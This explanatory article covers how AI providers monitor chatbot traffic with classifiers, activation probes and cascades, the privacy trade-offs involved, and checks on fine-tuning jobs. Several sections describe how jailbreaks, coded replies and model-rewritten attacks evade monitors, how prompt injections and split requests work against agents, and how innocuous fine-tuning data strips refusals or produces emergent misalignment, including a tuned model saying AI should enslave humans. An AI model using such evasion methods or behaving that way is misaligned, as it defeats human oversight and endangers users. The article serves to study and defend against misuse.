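# Monitoring AI Use with Other AI Systems While Protecting User Privacy

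## What a provider can see, and what automated monitoring does with it

Companies that offer AI models to the public check how people use them. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, forbid uses such as planning violence, writing malware or producing sexual material about children. They enforce those rules mainly with automated systems called monitors, many of them AI models too, that read users' prompts and the chatbot's replies and score the text for signs of misuse. A provider is the company that runs the chatbot's model and serves it to users or business customers. An exchange is one user prompt and the model's reply. A flag is the monitor's signal that an exchange or an account needs action or a closer look.

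Monitoring of this kind reduces users' privacy. People ask chatbots about their illnesses, marriages, debts and legal troubles, and a monitor cannot find the rare dangerous conversation without reading the ordinary ones around it. How much privacy users lose depends on details that few of them ever see: which machines hold the text in readable form, how long the provider keeps it, and when staff may look at it.

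### The path of a prompt

Suppose someone types a question about a medication into a chatbot app on their phone. Anyone who can unlock the phone and open the app can read the question. The app then sends it over HTTPS, the same encryption that protects online banking, so the owner of the Wi-Fi network and the internet carrier can see which company the phone connects to and roughly how much data passes, but they can't read the question.

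That protection ends at the provider. HTTPS keeps outsiders on the network from reading a message, but the provider is the intended recipient and holds the key. (In messaging apps with end-to-end encryption, the company in the middle only passes on text that it cannot read.) OpenAI's API is the interface through which other companies' software sends prompts to its models. For API customers who want their data processed in the United States or Europe, OpenAI uses the network company Cloudflare so that decryption takes place in the chosen region, according to its developer documentation. The medication question may therefore first become readable again on a contractor's machine.

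Next, a server cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns them into numbers and runs the model on them to compute a reply. In an ordinary service, the model cannot work on encrypted input, so the prompt and reply are in the server's memory in usable form during this step. Monitors also read them at this point, though some, called probes, read the model's internal activations instead of the text. The computation also produces a cache of intermediate results, which saves the model from processing the same long opening twice. OpenAI may hold this cache in encrypted form on the machine for up to 24 hours. The server sends the reply back to the phone over HTTPS.

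The provider usually keeps a copy of the exchange. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs of API traffic for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or if it needs the records to protect its services or other people from harm. The logs may contain the prompt, the reply and the output of classifiers, which are models that assign a text to a category such as harmful or harmless. Some features also store data for reasons other than abuse monitoring. For example, a saved conversation is kept until the customer deletes it. If the model passes part of the question to an outside tool, the tool's operator applies its own retention rules.

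Consumer chatbots have other data retention periods. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* lists those for Claude, and Tom's Guide's *Real people at AI companies may be reading your private chats* compares several products, including Google's Gemini.

| What the provider holds | Longest usual period | Source |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT: a chat that the user has deleted | 30 days after deletion, with legal and security exceptions | Tom's Guide |
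| Claude: a chat that the user has deleted | 30 days after deletion | Anthropic |
| Claude: chats that the user allows for training | 5 years, in de-identified form | Anthropic |
| Claude: chats flagged as breaking the rules | 2 years for the text, 7 years for the safety scores | Anthropic |
| Gemini: chats with activity history switched off | 72 hours | Tom's Guide |
| Gemini: chats that a human reviewer has read | 3 years, even if the user deletes the activity | Tom's Guide |

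Under the Claude retention figures, a safety score can remain on file for five years after the conversation it was based on is deleted. During that time, nobody can check the text to see whether the classifier was right.

### Checks before the reply and checks afterwards

Some monitors work while the user waits for a reply. OpenAI's classifiers assess text, images and audio in real time, according to its *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025). Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes classifiers that are prompted or specially trained versions of Claude. Several run at once, each looking for one type of harm. When a classifier detects a likely attempt to produce spam or malware, Anthropic can steer the reply by adding instructions to the system prompt (the standing text that tells the model how to behave). In a narrow set of cases, it stops the reply. Checks like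 these don't require stored conversations, because the classifier processes text that is already in the server's memory.

Other checks run later on stored records, because one exchange often shows very little. A request for a cheerful post about a candidate is ordinary, but several hundred such requests from accounts opened on the same afternoon look like an influence operation. To find such cases, Anthropic summarizes individual interactions and examines the summaries account by account. It also looks for unusual spikes in activity. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse*, OpenAI said in its October 2025 threat report that it concentrates on patterns of behaviour rather than isolated interactions. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) similarly warns, in discussing violence, that a message can seem harmless alone but worrying as part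 of a longer pattern. Detecting these patterns is the main safety argument for keeping users' text. A provider that keeps nothing loses most of these later checks, unless it finds another way to carry a warning from one exchange to the next.

A provider's response to a flag can be mild or severe. The provider can block or steer the reply, warn the user, stop the user from sharing a piece of content, or restrict, suspend or ban the account. All of these except steering appear in OpenAI's documents, including its content moderation page, *Trasparenza e moderazione dei contenuti* (2026). The provider can also pass the case to trained staff, who at OpenAI read the flagged material together with the surrounding conversation and may escalate it further. The last step is a referral to the police, which OpenAI reserves for an imminent and credible risk to other people.

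Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 1.45 million banned accounts for July to December 2025, with 52,000 appeals and 1,700 reversals. Anthropic thus reversed about 3% of the bans that users appealed. This figure doesn't measure the monitors' error rate, because Anthropic also bans accounts for reasons unrelated to dangerous text, such as use from an unsupported country. The great majority of banned users also never appealed, whether because they had broken the rules or because they opened an account elsewhere.

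### Why a model reads first

Providers rely on automated monitoring largely because of the volume of text. Anthropic says its classifiers must handle trillions of tokens. One trillion tokens is roughly 750 billion English words. A person reading 240 words a minute for eight hours a day, 250 days a year, would read about 29 million words a year, so it would take about 26,000 people a year to read one trillion tokens once. Automated monitoring is also expensive at this scale, and Anthropic names limiting computing costs as one of the engineering problems. Providers therefore have a strong incentive to run an inexpensive check on everything and a more expensive one on whatever the first check flags.

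The other reason is privacy. If a model does the first reading, people never see most conversations. In Microsoft's abuse monitoring of its hosted AI models, a language model may also do the follow-up review when classifiers flag a prompt, "instead of a human reviewer", and the monitoring system does not store text reviewed this way. Authorised employees review the prompt if the automated review is unavailable or its confidence is too low.

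Whether automated reading is harmless is debatable. If a classifier scores a text, finds nothing and keeps no record, no one learns anything about the user. But a company that relied on human readers could only sample its traffic, while a classifier makes it feasible to examine everything users type. The classifier also determines whose text staff will see, so its error rate is as much a privacy issue as a technical one.

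### Five questions about privacy

A company that calls its chatbot private may mean several things, and an assurance about one of them is little evidence about the rest.

With the services described here, a machine always reads the text. The model has to process the prompt to answer it, and a monitor usually processes it too. No setting in a user's account changes this.

*Does the provider store it?* Under a zero data retention (ZDR) agreement, a provider does not keep a customer's prompts and outputs after processing a request, though monitors can still read the text as it passes through. OpenAI offers ZDR only to API customers whom it approves. Even then, features that need storage, such as saved conversations, still store data, and the 24-hour cache remains. OpenAI's *Our commitment to zero data retention* explains that the company also keeps images that a classifier flags as possible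 child sexual abuse material so that they can be manually reviewed, because the law requires the company to report such material. ZDR also does not cover the administrative record of who changed which user, key or setting, according to OpenAI's *Admin and Audit Logs API for the API Platform*. In 2026, companies differed over whether a provider can offer ZDR on its most capable models and still police them. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that Anthropic began to require 30 days of retention for two of its models, while OpenAI tested a way to avoid retention.

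A provider's staff can read the content it stores, but they may not. Under one arrangement for business customers, OpenAI keeps their content in encrypted logs but bars its staff from reviewing it unless the law requires them to. Consumers have less control. Tom's Guide reports that Microsoft does not let Copilot users opt out of human review completely, and that OpenAI may review ChatGPT's "Temporary Chats" for abuse even though they never appear in the user's history.

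Providers may also use the text for other purposes, mainly training new models. Since March 2023, OpenAI has not trained on API data unless the customer opts in, but it may train on consumer ChatGPT conversations unless the user opts out. The training setting controls only that use of the text, though people easily mistake it for a general privacy setting. Tom's Guide found no major chatbot on which turning it off also rules out safety review.

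OpenAI's policy on government requests (2026) limits disclosure of user data to valid legal process and emergencies that involve a danger of death or serious injury. Anthropic notes that a US agency can ask it to preserve data for 90 days, and that the government can demand the content of conversations under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Neither company can hand over text it no longer has, so what a government can obtain depends on what the provider stores. A preservation request can lead the provider to keep a record it would otherwise have deleted after 30 days.

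Switching off training on a consumer chatbot changes the answer to one of the five questions. Zero data retention (ZDR) changes more of the answers for a business, at least for ordinary text, but an automated system still processes every word the business sends.

### What people disclose

Outsiders rarely see chatbot conversations, but for a time in 2025 many were publicly accessible. ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot let users create a public link to a conversation, and search engines and web archives had picked up many of these links, which surprised users who thought they were sharing only with a friend. *Chatbot Confessions*, a 2026 study by Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues, collected 102,627 of these conversations and analysed 100,342.

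The team discarded the chatbots' replies, which may contain invented addresses or phone numbers, and analyzed only the users' messages. First, pattern-matching rules found items with a fixed form, such as email addresses and card numbers, and replaced them with coded placeholders. Then a 20-billion-parameter language model, running on the team's own machine, searched the text for disclosures that fixed patterns can't catch, such as a medical condition, an employer, or a combination of city and job that points to one person. The model also rated how sensitive each item was, how closely it identified someone, and whether the text gave the actual value or only mentioned it.

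The model found private disclosures in 8,131 conversations, or 8.1%. Of the 9,623 separate disclosures, about three quarters were low-risk, typically an isolated detail such as a place. Another 1,984 were high-risk, and 247 were critical, a class that includes working passwords, health records of identifiable people and data about children. Disclosures were more common in long conversations. Of the 2,036 conversations that the researchers had to split because of their length, 20% contained a disclosure, and 60% of the disclosures in this group came in the last quarter of the conversation. The researchers think users may become less careful as a conversation goes on, but they acknowledge that a complicated problem may need more personal detail by the end.

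Shared chats are not a random sample of all chats. The paper treats 8.1% as a lower bound because people share what they consider fit to share, which is plausible. But the detector's mistakes make the figure less certain. When three privacy experts labelled 200 of the conversations by hand, the model had caught 69 of the 100 with disclosures and wrongly flagged 14 of the 100 without. The false-positive rate must be lower across the whole collection, because at 14% the model would have flagged at least 14% of all conversations, not 8.1%. The test conversations without disclosures were probably harder to classify than most, so the detector's true error rate on the collection is unknown. Location, the largest category, is also the one the model over-reported most, with 24 findings in the test against an average of about 12 for the experts.

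### Why rare dangers produce mostly false alarms

Three numbers determine what a monitor's flags are worth. The detection rate is the share of harmful items that it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. The base rate is the share of all items that are harmful in the first place. If *d*, *f* and *b* stand for these three, then

share of flags that are real = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

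In a hypothetical example, a provider handles 100 million conversations, of which 1,000 (1 in 100,000) are dangerous. Its monitor detects 90% of the dangerous conversations and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones, so it flags 900 dangerous conversations and about 100,000 harmless ones. Fewer than 1 flag in 100 is correct, and staff who read every flagged conversation would read about 100,000 harmless ones. If those contained private disclosures as often as the shared chats did, about 8,000 of them would expose something personal. The number would likely be higher, because conversations about despair, drugs or violence at home are especially likely to be flagged.

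Raising the detection rate to 99% hardly helps, because the monitor then flags 990 real cases among the same 100,000 false ones. Cutting the false positive rate to a tenth instead helps far more, raising the share of flags that are real to about 8%. The base rate matters just as much. For a type of misuse that occurs in 1 conversation in 1,000, nearly half of the original monitor's flags would be correct. A monitor with the same error rates can therefore work well for common misuse such as spam and poorly for rare misuse such as planned massacres.

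The usual remedy is to run a second check on whatever the first monitor flags. If the second check has a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%, and its errors are independent of the first monitor's, about 810 real cases and 1,000 harmless ones remain. Staff then read about 1,800 conversations instead of 101,000, and 45% of those are real cases, but the two checks together miss 190 dangerous conversations.

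The weak point in this calculation is the assumption that the two checks are independent, so that the second wrongly flags 1% of the harmless conversations that reach it, as it would with harmless conversations in general. But the harmless conversations that reach it are those the first monitor wrongly flagged, such as conversations with thriller writers, nurses asking about lethal doses, and people quoting threats they received. Whatever misled the first monitor is still in the text and may well mislead the second, especially if both are language models with similar training. If the second check wrongly flagged 30% of these conversations, 30,000 harmless ones would remain, and fewer than 3 in 100 of the remaining flags would be correct.

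Mollaeefar and colleagues measured systematic errors of this kind. Their model tended to flag a bare city name as a private location and to miss job titles and employers whose significance took several steps to infer. Running the same model again would presumably repeat both mistakes. A second check is more useful when it has information the first lacked, which is why reviewers at OpenAI look at the surrounding conversation and the account's behaviour over time. This requires the provider to keep more of the user's text and a person to read it.

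## Checking each exchange as it happens: text classifiers and probes

A monitor that works before the user sees the reply runs on every exchange, so it has to use little computation. It also needs a very low false positive rate, because each false positive interrupts someone who asked an ordinary question. The two main designs are text classifiers and probes. A text classifier is a second model that reads the prompt, the reply or both. A probe is a much smaller program that computes a score from the numbers the chatbot's own model produces while it works. Researchers at Anthropic and Google have combined the two, using a probe to select which exchanges go to the text classifier, which takes more computation.

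### Text classifiers

A text classifier scores a piece of text and flags it if the score is above a threshold the provider chooses. A developer can build one by prompting a general-purpose model to check text against a list of rules, or by training a smaller model on labelled examples. Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) took the second approach in *Constitutional Classifiers*. They wrote a "constitution", a set of rules for what the monitored model may and may not help with, and generated artificial training examples from it. When a new threat appears, the developers can change the rules and generate new examples. The examples of dangerous requests also don't have to come from real users.

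Their system had an input classifier for the prompt and an output classifier that read the reply as the model produced it. It was mainly meant to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, and especially universal jailbreaks, which work on most of the forbidden questions in a field. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the system cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but raised computing costs by 23.7% and the refusal rate on harmless queries by 0.38%. People invited to break the system through a bug bounty programme found one universal jailbreak.

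Neither classifier in the 2025 design checked the whole exchange. A reply in coded language can get past a classifier that was not given the prompt that set up the code. Such disguises also make the model's answers worse, because the model has to work through them too. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74% normally but 32% and 49% under two such attacks. The gap between the two attack scores suggests that attackers could find disguises that do less damage to the answers.

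To close the gap, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the pair with an exchange classifier. It checks the prompt, then checks the reply together with the prompt every few tokens as the reply is generated. Testers tried to break both designs by extracting answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The team counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if, for more than five of the questions, it produced answers that scored at least half as high on a checklist as an unguarded model's.

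The testers found 13 such attacks on the older design in 695,000 attempts, and 2 on the exchange classifier in 226,000. The second rate is about half the first, but this is weak evidence of an improvement, because at the older system's rate, 226,000 attempts would yield about four such attacks, and chance alone would produce two or fewer about one time in five. The time the attacks took also suggests an improvement, though again based on few cases. Testers needed an average of 27 hours for each of four universal attacks on the older design and 100 hours for the only one they found on the new one. The exchange classifier cost about 50% more to run than the pair it replaced.

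### Probes

A language model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token at each of its layers. These activations depend on that token and everything before it. The model uses them to produce its reply, and a probe reuses them to estimate whether the text is harmful.

The simplest kind is a linear probe. If *x* is the list of activations for one token, *w* a list of weights of the same length and *c* a constant, then

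*z* = *w*·*x* + *c*

*p* = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The product *w*·*x* is the sum of each activation multiplied by its weight. The second line converts the raw score *z* into a number between 0 and 1, the estimated probability of harm. With three activations (2, −1, 0.5), weights (1.5, 0.5, −2) and a constant of −1, the raw score is 0.5 and the probability is 0.62. Real activation lists are far longer, but the calculation is the same and takes much less computation than running a second language model.

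To train a probe, developers collect texts labelled harmful or harmless, run the chatbot's model on them and save the activations. An optimisation program then adjusts *w* and *c* to make the total error small, leaving the chatbot's model unchanged. The usual measure of error is −log *p* for a harmful text and −log(1 − *p*) for a harmless one. A harmful text with a *p* of 0.9 adds 0.1 to the total, while one with a *p* of 0.1 adds 2.3, so confident mistakes add the most. Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained the probes in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* on only 3,175 labelled examples.

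The labels describe whole texts, but the probe scores every token. To handle this mismatch, Cunningham and colleagues averaged the raw scores over a sliding window of neighbouring tokens during training, so that one odd token could not get a whole exchange flagged. They also gave more weight to the tokens that matter most to the classification. The probe can then score the opening of a conversation as harmless even if the conversation later turns dangerous.

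### Why long prompts are difficult

The Google team wanted to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Such requests resemble questions from people who defend computer systems, and many also look like ordinary programming. The team trained most of its probes only on short prompts, then tested them on other kinds of text, including prompts of around 900,000 tokens with a harmful request beside or within a large amount of harmless code.

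Averaging is the simplest way to combine a probe's token scores, but it works poorly on very long prompts. A harmful request of 100 tokens is only 1/9,000 of a 900,000-token prompt, so even very high scores on those tokens barely change the average. The averaging probe missed 99% of the long attacks.

Taking the highest score instead causes false alarms on long prompts. Suppose each harmless token has an independent one-in-a-million chance of a misleadingly high score. A harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens then has about a 59% chance of containing at least one such token. One of the probes that relied on maximum scores flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts.

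The other designs fall between these extremes:

- An exponential moving average mixes each token's score half and half with the running average so far. The probe then uses the highest value that this average reaches.
- An attention probe learns how much weight each token deserves and takes a weighted average over the whole prompt.
- A rolling-window probe takes such a weighted average within every run of ten tokens and uses the highest result. Kramár and colleagues selected this design for their further experiments.

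They also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and keeps the better ones, to try about 2,500 designs. The table compares several probes with Gemini models that received the prompt and instructions for classifying it.

| Monitor | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Long harmless prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Overall weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
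| Linear probe, plain average | 1.05% | 0.5% | 99.1% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 1.01% | 13.6% | 1.7% | 8.63% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 87.9% | 3.53% |
| Rolling-window probe | 0.7% | 1.2% | 3.0% | 2.64% |
| AlphaEvolve probe | 0.1% | 1.7% | 4.8% | 2.53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.7% | 0.2% | 55.4% | 3.71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.1% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 0.2% | 13.4% | 2.21% |

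The new probes performed nearly as well as the two larger Gemini classifiers at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Training an attention probe directly on long prompts reduced its overall error to 2.38% but made training 22 times more expensive.

The ranking depends on how heavily each kind of mistake is weighted. In the table's last column, flagging an ordinary prompt counts ten times as much as missing an attack. When Kramár and colleagues cut the weight of missed attacks to a fifth of its value in the table and set the thresholds again, the rolling-window probe beat both Flash and Pro, with an error of 0.88%, compared with 1.32% for Flash and 0.94% for Pro. Small differences between the better monitors also mean little, because the uncertainty is wide.

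False alarms are much more common for legitimate security questions than for ordinary prompts, so a programmer who works in security would run into them far more often than other users. The rolling-window probe flagged 6.7% of short, harmless cybersecurity prompts, which included questions about past breaches and requests to check code for weaknesses. Flash flagged 14.1% of them.

Anthropic argues that probes are harder to fool than classifiers that read text, because an attacker has less control over a model's activations than over its output. Google's results support this only in part. Against published jailbreaks, the rolling-window probe missed 2.4% of attacks and Flash missed 8.7%. But after Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote the attacks to disguise them, the probe missed 42% and Flash missed 21%. Kramár and colleagues say their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt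 to the defence.

Google has put probes for cyber misuse into public versions of Gemini, and the team says its findings informed that deployment. The error rates above come from prepared test sets, not the live service. The study also covered only prompts, so it doesn't show how well a probe would detect a reply turning harmful halfway through.

### Running the expensive check on a small share of traffic

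A cascade is a cheap check followed by an expensive one. In Google's version, the probe clears prompts that score below a lower threshold and flags those that score above an upper one. Gemini 2.5 Flash decides the cases in between, which made up less than a tenth of the test prompts. The cascade cost roughly a fiftieth as much as Flash alone and made fewer weighted errors, although the uncertainty ranges overlap.

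In Anthropic's cascade, by contrast, the first monitor can only pass an exchange on for a closer look, not block it. The developers can therefore set its threshold low enough to catch most attacks and accept many false alarms at this stage.

The savings are easy to work out for a million exchanges. Let one run of the expensive classifier cost 1 unit, so that checking everything costs 1,000,000 units. Cunningham and colleagues first tried a smaller text classifier, at about a third of the cost, as the first monitor. It escalated about 10% of exchanges:

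1,000,000 × ⅓ + 100,000 × 1 ≈ 433,000 units

The smaller classifier accounts for 77% of that total, so most of the money is spent on clearing harmless text. A probe removes almost all of this cost. *From Catching Bad Words to Understanding Bad Intent*, the United Nations University's summary of the research, reports that the probe in the final system escalates about 5.5% of exchanges. If the expensive classifier costs the same per exchange as before, the total falls to about 55,000 units, an eighth of the previous total. Cunningham and colleagues report a saving of the same size.

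For each escalated exchange, the system combines the two scores, weighting the probe at 55% and the text classifier at 45%. The combination works better than either alone because the two tend to make different mistakes. This partly addresses the worry that monitors in a cascade may share blind spots. It doesn't help when the probe fails to escalate a dangerous exchange, because the text classifier never runs on it.

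In a one-month shadow deployment, the system scored live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic without acting on the results. It flagged 0.05% of exchanges, or 500 in a million. At that rate, the second check in the example would clear about 54,500 of the 55,000 exchanges that reached it. Anthropic estimates that the system adds roughly 1% to the computation for Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 system.

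The final system also held up well against attack. In more than 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, testers found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. This doesn't establish that the probes made the system harder to break, because the same number of attempts would have produced one or two vulnerabilities at the earlier exchange classifier's rate. Bounty hunters also aren't the strongest attackers. When they tested the cascade without probes, they found no universal jailbreak that drew fully detailed answers, but experts outside the programme found one with considerable effort and automated tools.

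### How much of a conversation a monitor needs

These systems differ in how much text they examine, from a single prompt to a whole exchange. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) varied this amount in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*. They built about 6,200 artificial transcripts of AI agents, models that carry out tasks using tools such as email and web search. In some transcripts, a user splits a harmful project into innocent-looking requests. Others contain a prompt injection, a harmful instruction planted in material the agent reads, such as an email. The collection also includes harmless tasks and refusals by the agent.

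The researchers compared 17 monitor configurations. Most were general-purpose models with different instructions and different views of the conversation. They used three main measures. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. They also measured the detection rate when the monitor may flag at most 10% of harmless transcripts. The third measure, interval credit, is their own proposal and applies the same 10% limit. It is the share of harmful transcripts in which the monitor's first flag comes at the right time: no earlier than the agent's first commitment to a harmful action, and no later than the step that carries out the attacker's goal. These are results with Gemma 4, an open-weight Google model, as the monitor:

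| What the monitor sees | What it judges | Split requests: AUC | Split requests: detection rate | Split requests: interval credit | Injections: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message | The agent's action | 0.904 | 78% | 33% | 0.921 |
| User messages and tool results | Whether the goal is harmful | 0.945 | 94% | 14% | 0.511 |
| The whole conversation | The intent behind the tasks | 0.960 | 96% | 17% | 0.521 |
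| The whole conversation | The agent's latest action | 0.952 | 94% | 43% | 0.985 |
| Quotations from the whole conversation | How suspicious the agent's behaviour is | 0.953 | 93% | 50% | 0.990 |

For split requests, a monitor that sees the whole conversation does only slightly better than one that sees just the inputs. The difference in AUC is 0.015 with Gemma and 0.001 with Qwen3.6, another open-weight model. Earlier messages matter much more than the agent's replies. A monitor that saw only the current message missed 22% of the harmful transcripts, while those that saw all the inputs or the whole conversation missed 4% to 6%. The inputs include tool results, so the benchmark doesn't show how well a monitor would do with the user's words alone.

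The monitors differ more clearly in timing. Even the best one timed its first flag correctly in only half of the harmful transcripts with split requests. Nearly all the mistimed flags came too early, often over preparatory steps that did no direct harm. A monitor that judged the agent's latest action timed its first flag correctly in 43% of these transcripts, compared with 17% for one that judged the intent behind the tasks, although both saw the whole conversation. These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the thresholds on the test transcripts. Using thresholds fixed beforehand lowered interval credit by about 12 percentage points on average.

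For detecting prompt injections, the monitor's instructions matter more than the amount of text it is given. The planted instruction appears in every transcript, including those in which the agent ignores it, so a monitor that judges the content as a whole can't tell whether the agent followed it, even when given the entire conversation. A monitor given only a single message from the agent does far better, because it judges what the agent is about to do.

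The monitor in the table's last row uses two model calls. The first reads the conversation and picks out at least five quotations, and the second judges the conversation using only those quotations and the user's first message. The second call does about as well as monitors that see everything, so the final decision may not require the full text, though a model still has to read it to pick the quotations. If the same held for human reviewers, which the benchmark didn't test, providers could show them excerpts instead of entire conversations.

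Reading more text also takes more computation. In a conversation of ten equally long messages, a monitor that rereads the whole conversation after each message processes 55 messages' worth of text, while one that reads each message once processes ten. Probes should avoid most of this extra computation because the activations for the latest token already reflect the earlier conversation, but Pramod and colleagues did not test probes.

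Their monitors are far from ready for live traffic. A false positive rate of 10% is 200 times the share of exchanges that Anthropic's system flags, and five of the six main combinations of monitor and attack could not keep the rate within 2% at any useful threshold. The monitors also flagged conversations in which the danger had already passed. With most models, those that judged the agent's action still flagged 28% to 48% of conversations in which the agent refused at the point where it would have had to do something harmful. One Gemma model wrote most of the transcripts, so the results may not carry over to real users' conversations, which are messier and full of personal detail.

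### What checks during the request expose and what they miss

A check that runs while the user waits needs no stored text and no human reader, so its false alarms can do relatively little harm to privacy. The user loses an answer, but no employee reads about their illness or marriage. At Anthropic's rate of 0.05%, false alarms block at most about 1 exchange in 2,000.

That protection lasts only as long as the provider doesn't save what it flags. Anthropic, for example, can keep the text of chats for two years if they are flagged as breaking its rules. A probe that uses little compute may therefore increase the amount of private text stored, because it makes it practical to check every exchange.

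For privacy purposes, a probe still reads the conversation. Its score comes from the model's activations, which come from the text, and the same method can pick out almost any subject. Kramár and colleagues also tried their probe designs on 12 unrelated tasks, such as recognising news articles about politics, and the best designs reached a typical AUC of about 0.975. With a few thousand labelled examples, a provider could probably build a probe for political opinions or pregnancy as easily as one for cyberattacks, and users would have no way to notice it.

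Developing a monitor can require stored text even if running it doesn't. Google's harmless training examples included real user traffic with personal information removed. Anthropic generated examples from written rules but also used large collections of harmless prompts and replies.

The main safety limitation is that such a check can use only what arrives with the request. A chatbot normally receives the earlier messages of a conversation along with the new one, so a monitor can detect a plan that develops over twenty messages. But it can't connect a question on Monday with another on Thursday in a new conversation, or link requests from two accounts. Pramod and colleagues point out that the same problem arises when someone divides a harmful project among several AI agents. Each agent's transcript can look harmless, so a monitor that examines the transcripts separately can miss the harmful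 project.

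## Checking fine-tuning jobs: the training data and the model that results

Some business customers pay a provider to train its standard model further on their own examples, a process called fine-tuning. A harmful fine-tuning job can change every answer the new model gives, so the provider needs to check the job as well as the new model's later exchanges. The customer's examples may also contain confidential records about people who have never used the provider's service.

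### What the customer submits and what comes back

For supervised fine-tuning, the customer uploads a file of sample prompts, each with the answer the model should give. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* sets the minimum at 10 examples and recommends starting with 50. OpenAI trains a version of its model on the file and gives the customer an ID for the result. The customer's software then sends prompts to that ID through the API, as it would to a standard model. Because the tuned model runs on the provider's machines, the provider can test it before release and monitor it afterwards.

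Training adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make the answers in the training examples more probable. The model's learned refusals depend on the same weights, and ordinary fine-tuning does nothing to protect them. If the examples teach the model to obey requests it used to refuse, it may also obey other requests that the examples don't cover. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) cites earlier work in which ten suitable examples were enough to make a model answer harmful questions of all kinds.

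Customers can also cause this damage by accident. Egler and colleagues note that even fine-tuning on a standard public set of instructions and answers can weaken a model's refusals. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) reports that data without openly harmful content can erode safety training about as much as a deliberate attack.

Another method, reinforcement fine-tuning, gives a monitor less to scan. According to OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, the customer uploads prompts and a grader, which assigns a numerical score to each answer. The platform generates several answers to each prompt and trains the model towards those with high scores. The grader therefore largely determines what the model learns, which a monitor would miss if it scanned only the prompts.

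### What providers check today

A provider can scan the training file, test the tuned model before release, and monitor the model's exchanges once people use it. Microsoft described the first two checks in a March 2025 version of its developer documentation. An automated system scans the training data as the customer imports it. If the system detects harmful content above a set severity, the job fails and the customer gets a message naming the type of harm, such as violence or self-harm. Microsoft does not charge for the failed job. After training, Microsoft tests the model for harmful responses before the customer can deploy it.

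OpenAI's guide covers only the test of the finished model. OpenAI assesses the model's behaviour in 13 categories, including hate, illicit advice, instructions for self-harm and sensitive data. Each category has a pass threshold, and OpenAI blocks the model if too many examples in any category fail. The customer learns which categories failed and can change the training data and try again.

OpenAI seems to scan training files as well, judging by complaints from customers. Thread titles under *fine tuning problems* on its developer forum include one about an "Unsafe training file" and another about a file that OpenAI rejected although it had passed the company's public moderation tool. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer described training a model on examples that turned questions about data into plans for analysis. The model failed the safety test, the customer reported,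 although an earlier job with the same data and settings had passed. Someone replied that OpenAI had released an update to prevent this from happening again. These are individual complaints, so they don't show how often the checks go wrong.

OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organisations that had never used fine-tuning lost access on 7 May 2026, and active customers can create jobs until 6 January 2027. Their tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires the underlying base models. Microsoft extended fine-tuning of two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and said in early 2026 that it would be the only provider to offer this from April.

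Once a tuned model is in use, the provider can monitor it with the same kinds of classifiers and probes it uses on its standard models. This is the only check that covers users' real requests, so it can catch behaviour that no test prompt brought out. However, fine-tuning can change the activations that a probe reads, so the provider would have to confirm that a probe built for the original model still works on the tuned one.

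### Why scanning examples one by one is not enough

A harmful training set can consist of examples that each look harmless. Egler and colleagues collected eight training sets of this kind from published attacks and ran them through OpenAI's moderation tool. The tool flagged nothing in most of them, and much of what it did flag was ordinary text, such as a passage about people's fear of death. All eight also got through the defences in OpenAI's fine-tuning service at the time.

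Scanning examples individually also can't predict what the model will learn from them together. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming examples whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. The examples didn't concern violence or how AI should treat people, but the tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers to a selected set of unrelated questions about 20% of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. This spread from a narrow task to general misbehaviour is called emergent misalignment.

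In a control experiment, the user in the training examples asked for insecure code to use in a computer security class. The model learned to write flawed code but did not develop the wider misbehaviour. A scanner that looked only for flaws in the code would treat the two training sets alike, although one produced a much more dangerous model. To find the difference, the provider has to ask the finished model about subjects the training file doesn't cover.

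The test questions also need to be varied. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff et al., 2026) describes the effect as broad but uneven across questions, so a short test could easily include only questions that the model still answers normally.

### An AI agent that investigates the job

Egler and colleagues built an agent to audit fine-tuning jobs. They gave Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, access to the training file, the original model and the tuned model. The agent could read individual examples, get a summary of the whole file, put the same question to both models and run Python code. It could also run a benchmark of 330 harmful requests, either in its standard form or adapted to something suspicious in the file. It then gave the job a risk score from 0 to 10.

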